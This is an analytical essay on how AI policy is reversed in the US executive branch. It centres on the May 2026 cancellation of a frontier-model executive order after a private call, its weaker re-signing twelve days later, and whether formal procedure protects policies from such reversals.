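# Procedural entrenchment as a guard against personalized reversals of AI policy

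## What a personalized reversal is, and what it takes to undo a policy

On May 21, 2026, President Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on frontier models (the most capable AI models of the day) hours before the ceremony. He did so after talking privately with the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Twelve days later he signed a slightly weaker version, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

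Officials from several agencies had spent weeks negotiating this executive order, a president's written directive to the executive branch. Can formal approvals, commitments between agencies and written records protect AI safety policy from a few people who have influence with the president, or do they mainly keep bad decisions in place?

### What counts as a personalized reversal

A personalized reversal is a policy change that a few people bring about through private access to the decision-maker, outside the ordinary process. The definition depends on how the change is made, not on its result. It covers the reversal of a policy that has been through the process and lacks only a signature, as in May. It excludes the use of private access to create a policy where none existed. Zuckerberg reportedly also had a hand in a case of this second kind. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*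 (Gold, 2026) traced a White House pact of September 2026 to ideas that the Meta chief executive began forming at a state dinner the week before. That pledge was a reversal only if it displaced an earlier plan.

Presidents often undo their predecessors' policies, which is different from a personalized reversal. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) follows one small policy through four presidents. George H. W. Bush required federal contractors in 1992 to tell employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Each reversal followed an election that brought in a new president.

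A revision based on new evidence is also not a personalized reversal, because people who took no part in the decision can check the reason for it. The May order was such a revision. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that an administration proud of cutting rules for AI developers took up model testing after Anthropic's Mythos model showed unprecedented ability in cyber operations.

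Open lobbying is harder to separate from a private call, because the lobbyist may want exactly what the caller wants. In the week of the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists published a letter urging the president to test and approve powerful models before release. The letter was pressure, but opponents could read and answer it. According to press accounts that Kahn cites, Sacks attended official briefings on the order, indicated no opposition there, and then telephoned the president.

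The definition requires that access caused the reversal, which outsiders can seldom prove, so applying the label to a particular case usually means weighing anonymous accounts. One of the sources who spoke to Axios, for example, said the cancellation happened mainly because Trump "just hates regulation." If a president already leans toward reversal, a call may affect only its timing.

The cancellation fits the definition even if Sacks was right on every point. He reportedly argued that voluntary vetting would become licensing in all but name, and that a later administration could make it compulsory. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, wanted the order signed, but they grant much of this, acknowledging that a 90-day window before release is a real drawback in a fast race and that a voluntary program can become the template for a mandatory one. But no one on the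 call replied to Sacks, and a president who hears only one side has a poor chance of telling whether the caller is right or merely persuasive. In a meeting, an official could have pointed to the draft's clause disclaiming any mandatory licensing scheme, and Sacks could have answered that no such clause binds the next president.

That doesn't make the people inside the process reliable. Rudalevige (2020), in *Central Clearance as Presidential Management*, quotes budget director Harold Smith's 1946 warning to President Harry Truman that neither the judgments nor the facts of cabinet officers "can be altogether trusted," since personal ambition and experience of only one segment of government color both. An outsider who phones the president could cite this warning with some justification, although Smith's remedy was a separate staff to check all incoming information, which is very different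 from a friend's phone call. "Personalized reversal" is therefore a neutral description, and some personalized reversals will be improvements.

### Procedural entrenchment and its three devices

Procedural entrenchment means making a policy harder to reverse through the steps it has gone through or the steps a reversal must go through. It is one kind of entrenchment, which Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* as making political change more difficult than it otherwise would, or should, be. A policy that lasts only because voters still want it is not entrenched. Entrenchment need not involve procedure. For example, no legal barrier protects Social Security, the US public pension, from repeal, but the program created a large group of people ready to defend it.

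Levinson and Sachs find two common baselines for judging whether an arrangement is "more difficult" to change. One is how difficult change would be under a process closer to majority rule. The other is how difficult the arrangement was to create. By the second measure, an ordinary executive order is the opposite of entrenched, because it may take weeks of bargaining to create but only one signature to revoke.

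A formal approval is a recorded sign-off by an official or body whose consent the process requires. It can stop a reversal only if the reversal also requires sign-off. That requirement adds a veto point, a step at which one person or body can halt the decision. Approvals that a policy received when it was adopted do not by themselves make it harder to reverse.

An interagency commitment is an agreement, concurrence or assigned duty that ties two or more agencies to a policy. An agency whose staff and authority depend on the policy has reason to object to a reversal and to explain to the president what else would be lost. But the agency has to hear about the threat in time, and one official told reporters that Sacks had called "unbeknownst to anybody."

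A documented record is the written evidence, reasons, objections and contacts behind a decision. It makes it harder to change a policy without explanation, because a judge, legislator or reporter can compare the old reasons with the new decision and ask why they were dropped. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can compel an answer.

### How a draft order reaches the president

All three devices appear, in weak form, in the clearance of draft executive orders. President John F. Kennedy set the formal procedure in 1962, and the National Archives' *Executive Order 11030* (1962) gives the text with later amendments. The originating agency sends its draft to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget and coordination staff, with a letter explaining the order's purpose, background and effect. If the OMB director approves, the draft goes to the Attorney General,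 who considers its form and legality. The Office of the Federal Register then checks it for clerical errors and passes it to the president. If the OMB director or the Attorney General disapproves, the draft may still go to the president with a statement of the reasons, so neither veto point is binding.

Most of the work happens when OMB circulates the draft to every agency likely to have an interest and collects comments on policy, law and wording, a step that Kennedy's text does not describe. Richards (2021) reports in *Executive Orders* that this commonly takes at least three drafts and three rounds of comments, and that presidents seldom take a direct part. After the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel certifies the text, the White House Staff Secretary confirms that the relevant offices around the president support it, then sends it to the president with a memo on any remaining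 disagreements.

Rudalevige reconstructs one case from the files. In August 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed an order on health risks to children, and it sent OMB a draft in January 1997. Some seventeen agencies and White House offices took part. All favored protecting children, but many objected to the means. Notes from a meeting on April 1 record the complaint "Weakened already," and Clinton personally asked for lighter analysis requirements before issuing the order on April 21. In this case, clearance produced broad agreement and a weaker policy. It also left enough records for Rudalevige to work out years later who had wanted what.

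The procedure has two large gaps. The first is that Kennedy's order sets no penalty for skipping it, and presidents have issued important orders without it. The *New York Times* reported that Trump signed the first travel ban of 2017 "with little or no legal review." The second gap, which bears directly on May 2026, is that the clearance rules govern only what officials may put before the president. They don't cover what the president hears from anyone else, or require a president who declines to sign a cleared draft to give a reason or consult the agencies that negotiated it.

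### The ladder of instruments

How exposed a policy is to a phone call depends heavily on its legal form. The times below are rough.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned draft | The president, or staff who stop forwarding it | No formal act | Minutes |
| Executive order | The president; Congress by statute | A new signed order | A day |
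| Agency guidance | The issuing agency | A notice of withdrawal, usually without public comment | Days to weeks |
| Interagency agreement | A party to it, under its terms; the president, by instructing the agencies | Written notice, often with a waiting period | Days to months |
| Final rule | The issuing agency; a court; Congress | A new rulemaking, with reasons that can withstand a lawsuit | Often a year or more |
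| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or two thirds of both houses | A repeal bill | Months to years, if ever |

A draft policy can fail without anyone revoking it. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes another AI order, which would have created a self-regulatory organization for the makers of the most advanced models. The draft circulated inside the administration and then stalled.

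Even after an order is signed, a president can normally revoke it "without delay," as Richards puts it, and without consulting the other branches. The exception is an order that Congress has written into statute, as it did with a series of sanctions on Russia. A president who wants to end those must follow the procedure in the law. Congress seldom intervenes, whether to preserve an order or to undo it. One study that Richards cites found that it had modified fewer than 4% of executive orders.

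Guidance documents explain how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers. An agreement between executive agencies needs the consent of each, but they all answer to the same president, so it restrains agency heads much more than it restrains the president.

A policy becomes much harder to undo once it is a final rule. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them. Under its standard method, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone interested, considers them, and issues a final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Repealing a rule also counts as rulemaking, so a president can order an agency to start a repeal, but the agency must then go through the whole process again, beginning with the notice. For important rules, the agency must also prepare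 a cost-benefit analysis for White House review, and it should expect a lawsuit after the repeal.

The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* (APA) exempts interpretive rules and general statements of policy from notice and comment, which is why guidance is so easy to undo. It also lets an agency skip both steps for "good cause" if the agency finds them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest and gives its reasons in the rule. The APA does not apply to the president. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that courts cannot review a president's own actions under it.

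Administrative lawyers have long complained that this procedure slows rulemaking or makes agencies give up on it, a problem they call ossification. *Sticky Regulations* (Nielson, 2018) argues that slow rulemaking also has an advantage. Companies invest in what a regulator wants only if they expect the rule to outlast the investment, and they have reason to expect that when no agency can change the rule quickly. By that reasoning, an AI developer would be more willing to build a costly testing program around a final rule than around an executive order.

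Statutes are at the top of the ladder, and Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude that as long as this administration remains open to "policy by phone call," stability in AI policy will have to come from Congress. They are right that statutes are the hardest to repeal, but an administration can also decline to enforce them. In Notice & Comment's *Attempted Administrative Entrenchment*, the law professor Zachary Price recalls that Congress passed a bipartisan ban on TikTok unless its Chinese owners sold, and that Trump suspended the law by promising not to enforce it. Price regards the legal theory behind such promises as unlawful, but TikTok kept operating. He also describes how the administration has fired staff and diverted funds at agencies it dislikes, which leaves their legal powers in place but nobody to use them. The ladder ranks instruments by how hard they are to repeal, but an executive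 that is content to leave the text alone can make any of them ineffective fairly quickly.

### Two errors

Every step added to the process for undoing a policy makes it less likely that a phone call will undo a good policy, but also more likely that a bad one will survive because procedure protects it. The second risk is lock-in, where a policy persists after the reasons for it have failed.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), an economics paper, models the trade-off with two people who screen projects independently. Each approves a good project with probability p and a bad one with a lower probability q. If one approval is enough, a good project gets through with probability p(2 − p); if both must approve, the probability falls to p². Replacing p with q gives the probabilities for a bad project. Requiring only one approval therefore lets through more bad projects, while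 requiring both rejects more good ones.

If the project is a proposed reversal, and p and q have made-up values of 0.8 and 0.3, a president deciding alone carries out 80% of the justified reversals and 30% of the unjustified ones. Requiring a second official's consent lowers those figures to 64% and 9%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the share of proposed reversals that are justified and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If half of 100 proposed reversals are justified, the second sign-off blocks about ten bad ones and eight good ones. If 90 are justified, it blocks about two bad ones and fourteen good ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad reversal does at least about seven times as much harm as missing a good one. Someone who thinks most AI safety rules are mistakes and someone who thinks losing a single safeguard could be catastrophic can therefore accept the same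 arithmetic and disagree completely about procedure.

The arithmetic also assumes that the officials decide independently. If the second official serves at the president's pleasure and signs whatever the president wants, the extra approval screens out nothing and only takes time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) notes that the hours and delays involved in getting a committee to agree are themselves a drawback.

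Veto points favor whatever is already in force, so adding approvals can also hinder a policy that has not yet been adopted. Until Trump signed, no order was in force, and each further round of clearance gave opponents another chance to stop the text and a few more days to lobby against it by phone.

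## The AI executive order pulled and then signed in 2026

The order that Trump called off on May 21 originated in a product announcement. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model that the company said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and gave it to selected technology companies and banks so they could repair their software first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

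By then the White House was deciding case by case who could use the model. Kahn cites press reports that the White House stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access, and calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable in tests by OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, but officials did not apply the same scrutiny to it. An executive order would give officials a common procedure for both models.

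### Weeks of bargaining, one evening of calls

The agencies disagreed about who should run that procedure. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead, since its testing center already had agreements with developers. The intelligence agencies also wanted the job, and Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos from the Treasury. Advisers also disagreed about how strict the review should be. Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, publicly suggested that the government might license AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers." LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarizes three camps that anonymous officials described to Politico: Sacks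 wanted a light touch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tight restrictions on models such as Mythos, and Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look.

The draft followed Wiles and Bessent's position. Officials briefed the leading companies on it, and Anthropic and OpenAI indicated support, but others in the industry asked for changes. The Politico report *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (Cai, Haslett and Wendler, 2026) cites three people who said that industry officials wanted to cut the review window from 90 days to 14. One person added that the industry also wanted the intelligence agencies in charge. The draft kept the 90-day window but met the second request. A summary that officials shared with companies on Tuesday, May 19 gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models the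 order would cover.

Sacks had stepped down as the White House's "AI and crypto czar" in March and now co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that science adviser Michael Kratsios, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and staff secretary Will Scharf briefed him on the draft. Sacks reportedly signaled that he could accept the text. A senior White House official told Politico that colleagues thought he was "generally happy" with it.

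On Wednesday, May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. That night Sacks began raising concerns, and on Thursday morning he called Trump. Frazier and Rozenshtein write that the White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, with some executives already flying to Washington. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China.

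Whether Musk and Zuckerberg also called Trump before he declined to sign is disputed. Axios and the *Washington Post*, citing anonymous sources, put their conversations with him between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk wrote on X, "This is false," adding that he did not know what was in the order and that Trump "only spoke to me after declining to sign." Meta also said Zuckerberg had spoken to the president only afterward. The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* carries both denials. The men and companies involved have an interest in how the story reads, and so do the officials who told it, so the conflict can't be settled from their statements. The case for calling the cancellation a personalized reversal therefore rests mainly on Sacks's call, which a senior official and two other people described to Politico. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

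Semafor reported, again from unnamed people, that Sacks and the other opponents succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and staff of the vice president were receptive. If that is right, the opponents had allies with ordinary access to the process, who could have raised the same points in a meeting.

### Twelve days to a signature

The fullest account of the revival is WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, which relies on two officials and other unnamed sources. Executives at several of the largest AI firms told the administration that their models would keep getting more powerful and that it could not put off an order forever. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross resumed work on the text, and officials worked through the last weekend of May. On Monday, June 1, they held a high-level meeting that Sacks joined by phone. Trump concluded that the industry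 would accept a 30-day window and approved the order that night. Aides wrote the final language on Tuesday morning, and he signed it the same day, without a ceremony. The Federal Register published it on June 5 as *Executive Order 14409* (2026).

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces a leaked copy of the May draft in full, so readers can compare it with the text the White House released. The leaker is anonymous, but the draft matches the released text almost word for word, which is good evidence that it is genuine.

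| Provision | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners" | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Consultation on the review process | Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Secretary of Commerce, through the director of NIST |
| Who decides which models are covered | Director of the NSA, after consulting others | Same |
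| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Same |
| Mandatory licensing | Disclaimed | Same wording |
| Rights that anyone could enforce in court | None | Same |

The remaining differences are minor ones of wording and numbering. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the second change added the Commerce Secretary to a chain that had bypassed him. That change may have been a concession in the dispute over who would test models.

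In both texts, the window runs until a model's release to "other trusted partners," such as operators of critical infrastructure, though press reports usually described it as the time before public release. These partners would receive the model before the public did, so the total delay could exceed 30 days. But both figures are maximums in a voluntary scheme, so a developer could have offered less time.

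The licensing clause, Section 3(c), is the same in both versions. Under it, nothing in the section may be read to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Citing a source, Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, with pushing for this language, and Sacks with keeping the framework voluntary. The leaked draft already contained both features, so the phone call did not add them. Sacks must have won them before the cancellation or defended them afterward against colleagues who wanted a compulsory scheme.

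On the day of the signing, Sacks wrote on X that the shorter window was "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying releases, according to *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) on NewsBusters, a conservative media-criticism site. He also wrote that participants in the discussions had agreed to apply the order only to models with a marked jump in cyber capability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order does not contain that limit and leaves the threshold to the NSA director, so the understanding Sacks described holds only as long as the officials who reached it choose to honor it.

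Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, wrote in a client note from the lobbying firm BGR Group that Sacks had perhaps won the delay but ultimately lost, because Trump signed "practically the same document." He noted that the fear of voluntary review becoming mandatory was as good or bad a reason to object in June as in May.

### Did the call matter?

Trump's dislike of regulation, the simplest rival explanation, probably made him easy to persuade, but it doesn't explain why he changed his mind twice in twelve days. One of Axios' sources gave it as the main reason, and his public remarks fit it. Someone keener on the order might have called Bessent before canceling. But if that dislike had settled the matter, Trump would have refused in June as well, when the scheme was still voluntary and the NSA still decided whom it covered. He had also let his staff invite the chief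 executives to a signing.

Four people told Politico that the postponement was partly due to chief executives who could not come at short notice, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all expected to send deputies. Avoiding an awkward photo opportunity is a reason to postpone a signing, but not to shorten a review window. Trump eventually signed with no executives present.

The change in the review window is the best evidence that private access mattered. Industry officials had asked for 14 days during negotiations, but the draft on the eve of the ceremony still gave the government 90. After Sacks spoke to the president, the figure fell to 30. The same companies might have won a cut by continuing to press the agencies, and Trump's approval depended on whether industry as a whole would go along. Still, private access most likely delayed the order by twelve days and took up to 60 days off the government's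 review, but left the policy otherwise intact.

None of that shows whether the change was for the worse. Someone with access to the president could have raised an objection that his staff had wrongly dismissed.

### The objectors' case

Sacks accepted that Mythos was dangerous. But on his podcast that May, he argued that pre-release approval was "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because Anthropic and its rivals were already keeping such models from the public. He also told Trump that the companies were cooperating with the government. On this view, the order would have added delay and a bureaucracy but no protection, and people he called "doomers" were using one alarming model to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington."

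The practical objection to the 90-day review was that labs that submitted a model would ship later than those that didn't, so the most cooperative developers would lose ground to their American rivals, and perhaps to Chinese ones. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, pointed out that companies had recently released six models within three months. With 90 days for each, a reviewer could have had to test all six at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who cite him, doubt that the Commerce Department's testing center has the staff for that. One industry source also asked Axios whether a company could share its model with allied governments for their own tests during a review.

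Another fear was that the voluntary review would become compulsory. Section 3(c) offers less protection against this than it appears to. Sacks wrote in June that the order "expressly forbids" a licensing regime, but the clause says only that the section does not create the authority for one, and it does not bind a later president or Congress. Customers or officials might also treat participation as obligatory long before any rule changed. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes a partial precedent in which power over American securities brokers moved from their private self-regulators to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which increasingly set the rules and reviewed the private bodies' decisions. Cato concedes that some of this was justified, since the self-regulators could fine firms and shut them out of the market. The parallel is loose because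 the voluntary review in the May draft gave no one such powers.

Both texts also give officials discretion. The NSA director applies a classified test to decide which models are covered, and officials help choose the partners who get early access. Juan Londono, a policy analyst at Cato, told O'Brien that this was a "dangerous precedent" and that a government could "weaponize" it against companies it was fighting, as it was then fighting Anthropic. He still thought the signed order was a step in the right direction.

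Frazier and Rozenshtein concede the delay, the risk of hardening, and the risk that officials will pick winners. They say reasonable people can weigh these drawbacks differently, but they think the cyber threat justifies them. Their main reply is that having no order would also cause problems. They argue that government access to new models would continue through back channels, on terms that officials set case by case, an arrangement that the former White House adviser Dean Ball called "opaque and essentially lawless." Large firms unsure whether a new model was safe might put off using it. They also argue that after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House with no procedure would improvise one under pressure and probably overreach.

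Events soon supported part of this reply. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which "effectively took" them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Officials evidently did not need a voluntary program to compel a developer, because they could use other legal powers. That weakens the claim that refusing to sign would have prevented licensing. It also complicates Frazier and Rozenshtein's argument, because signing the order did not end case-by-case coercion.

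The objectors had a reasonable point about the length of the window, and the government gave them most of what they wanted. Their worry about hardening was also legitimate, but the cancellation did nothing to address it because the signed order kept the clause unchanged. Nobody has published evidence on how long reviewers need to find the dangerous capabilities of a model like Mythos, so it is unclear whether 30 days is adequate or whether the extra 60 would have helped much.

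### What the procedure did

Formal approval could do little here because Sacks was an outside adviser whose consent no rule required. As far as press accounts show, his reported assent was only spoken. It may even have done harm, because officials who believed he was content had no reason to prepare an answer to his objections or warn the president that he might call. If he had accepted in writing, aides could have shown Trump the document and asked what had changed, though Sacks could still have changed his mind.

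The agreement among the agencies did not bind the president either, and it was never very firm. Commerce, the intelligence agencies and the Treasury had all been competing for the lead. Bessent's department benefited from the result, since it would help design the review and would set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The draft also required the agencies to consult the White House chief of staff, acting through the National Cyber Director. So Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross, the three people who revived the order, all had a part in carrying it out.

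Procedure failed to prevent the order from being pulled, but it may have helped revive it. Weeks of bargaining had produced a finished text and a group of senior officials with a stake in it, which may be why the second attempt took only twelve days, with the last edits on the morning of the signing. This is an inference, as no official has explained the speed that way, and there were other causes. The large AI companies wanted a settled framework, Bessent wanted to open talks with China that had been waiting for one, and Wiles had the rank to put the matter back before the president. The three officials may also have had their roles in the draft because they already cared about the policy, rather than caring about it because of those roles.

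The written record helped outsiders more than insiders. Because someone leaked the draft, reporters and lobbyists could see within hours of the signing what Sacks's intervention had changed. No procedure required the White House to publish the draft, the agencies' comments or a log of the calls. Without the leak, the public would have had only the signed order and the president's remark that he had disliked "certain aspects" of an earlier one.

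### A framework that officials would not publish

Trump gave the agencies until August 1 to write the classified test and the voluntary framework. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for its clearinghouse in the next year's budget. The report also warned that developers could decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Under Section 5(c), nobody can sue to enforce the order's terms.

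Meanwhile, companies were sharing models with the government. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave officials early access to a cyber model later that month. On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time, but declined to describe it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order required secrecy for the benchmark test but not for the framework. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified.

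Officials went through the document with a select group of companies the next day. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who spoke anonymously. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects their accounts. They say the document covers closed-source models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either condition. Developers submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. Several officials then review it in a secure environment that logs all access, and the company's own employees may face limits on using the model. Models whose trained parameters anyone can download seem to fall outside the framework, although Chinese models of that kind are among those that worry Washington most.

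Critics who otherwise agree on little objected to this secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants fewer rules, called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Sacks had predicted something similar, though a developer could still decline to take part. Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" models from the large firms involved.

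Secrecy has mixed effects on a policy's durability. Outsiders cannot attack or lobby against terms they cannot see, but they cannot defend them either. If officials weakened the framework after another phone call, outsiders would have no public text to compare with the new version.

### The self-regulator and the September accord

Over the summer, support grew for a more ambitious proposal to create a body for frontier AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American securities brokers under federal supervision. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a business-minded legal group, counted Bessent, Senator Dave McCormick and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis among the proposal's supporters. Cato's history of the securities industry applies most directly to this proposal, because such a body could have real power over its members.

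The draft order for such a body is known only from two people who had seen it and spoke to The Information. Bessent's support had helped rescue the June order in less than two weeks, but this draft had stalled by late August, so a draft and a powerful sponsor are evidently not enough. The self-regulator was a bigger step, however, and there is no sign that the agencies ever agreed on the order's text. The available reporting also does not establish that a private call stopped it.

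On September 29 the White House turned to a voluntary accord, which Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. This was the pledge that Gold traced to Zuckerberg's ideas. Zuckerberg signed for Meta and Musk for xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' findings. Some already did these things or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of naming an overseer and a committee of about ten people. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other."

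Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that neither side announced any means of enforcement. Trump published the text on his own social media site as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence," according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The accord is easier to abandon than Executive Order 14409, since a company or a president can walk away without signing anything. But the companies' names are on a public document, which gives reporters and shareholders something to hold them to, an advantage over the unpublished framework.

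The accord also contains a sentence that Sacks might have pointed to in May: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Zuckerberg, whose company had denied that he lobbied against the voluntary review, told reporters that the accord was "a start." Two weeks later, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path toward self-regulation but thought it left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

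## Other AI policies the executive branch reversed in 2025 and 2026

The frontier AI order had no legal force when Trump pulled it in May 2026, because he had not yet signed it. His administration also reversed three AI policies that were already in force: President Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, a rule on worldwide exports of AI chips, and limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. These policies ranged from a letter to a single company to a published regulation, so comparing them gives a rough idea of whether more formal procedure makes a policy safer from reversal.

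### Biden's order and its parts

Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. Its most demanding provision told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models," meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and how they protected the weights. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until Commerce defined the covered models more precisely, the requirement covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

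The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump did so within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The document he signed revoked 78 of Biden's presidential actions and gave no reasons specific to AI. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. The parts of Biden's order fared differently from the order itself.

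The reporting duty ended when Trump revoked the order. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 law it relied on, allows a president to demand such information from industry but does not require him to, so officials no longer had to collect the reports.

Commerce had been trying to give that duty a firmer basis. In September 2024 its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports from developers and cluster owners. BIS took comments for a month but did not issue a final rule before Biden left office. Because a proposed rule isn't binding, the new administration could stop the regulation by not finalizing it.

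The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept much more of its AI guidance. In a 2024 memorandum, it had told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish yearly inventories of their AI systems, and apply minimum safeguards to systems that could affect people's rights or safety. A second memorandum covered purchasing. Trump ordered revisions on January 23, 2025, and OMB replaced both memoranda that April. The new versions dropped much of the material on equity and merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI." But they kept the chief AI officers, the inventories, testing before deployment, impact assessments, and human oversight.

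One reason is that these memoranda did not depend on Biden's order alone. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required OMB to issue such guidance, and a 2022 statute required the inventories. In December 2020, Trump himself had ordered agencies to make inventories. OMB could rewrite the guidance, but it could not eliminate it without violating the 2020 statute.

The AI Safety Institute also survived, although no statute protected it. The Commerce Department set it up inside NIST in November 2023, and by the following summer it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and refocused it on national security risks and voluntary standards. The center is the testing body whose role the agencies fought over in 2026.

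The surviving parts may have lasted because they had a statute or an organization behind them, or because they faced no political opposition. The memoranda bound only the government, and the institute worked with companies that had agreed to cooperate. Both of the parts that disappeared placed compulsory duties on private firms, which the new administration opposed on principle. Either explanation fits this pattern, and a single order is not enough evidence to separate them.

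Some of the revoked policy returned in a weaker form about sixteen months later, in an order that Trump signed in June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls that order his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Like Biden's 2023 order, it is meant to give the government early knowledge of dangerous models. But the government now asks developers for access instead of requiring reports, and uses a classified test instead of a public computing threshold. Officials changed their minds because of what Mythos could do, not because of the procedure behind the 2023 order.

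### A rule that Commerce stopped enforcing by press release

The diffusion rule had a stronger legal form. BIS published its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on January 15, 2025, five days before Biden left office. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which binds companies before the agency has considered public comments. The rule required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and, for the first time, to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, with exceptions for close allies and for data centers that met security conditions. Most of the requirements had a compliance date of May 15.

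Chip companies, including Nvidia, openly opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, as were Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and other business leaders. The coincidence is a reason for suspicion but not proof that Huang's access decided the matter, since the new administration had its own reasons to drop a rule that the other party's administration had issued in its last week.

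The press release did not repeal the rule. The best account of what Commerce did and failed to do is *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. In the web version of the press release, Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while in the PDF it had "initiated" one. Commerce told GAO in January 2026 that it had only begun the process. It had taken none of the formal steps, and the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.

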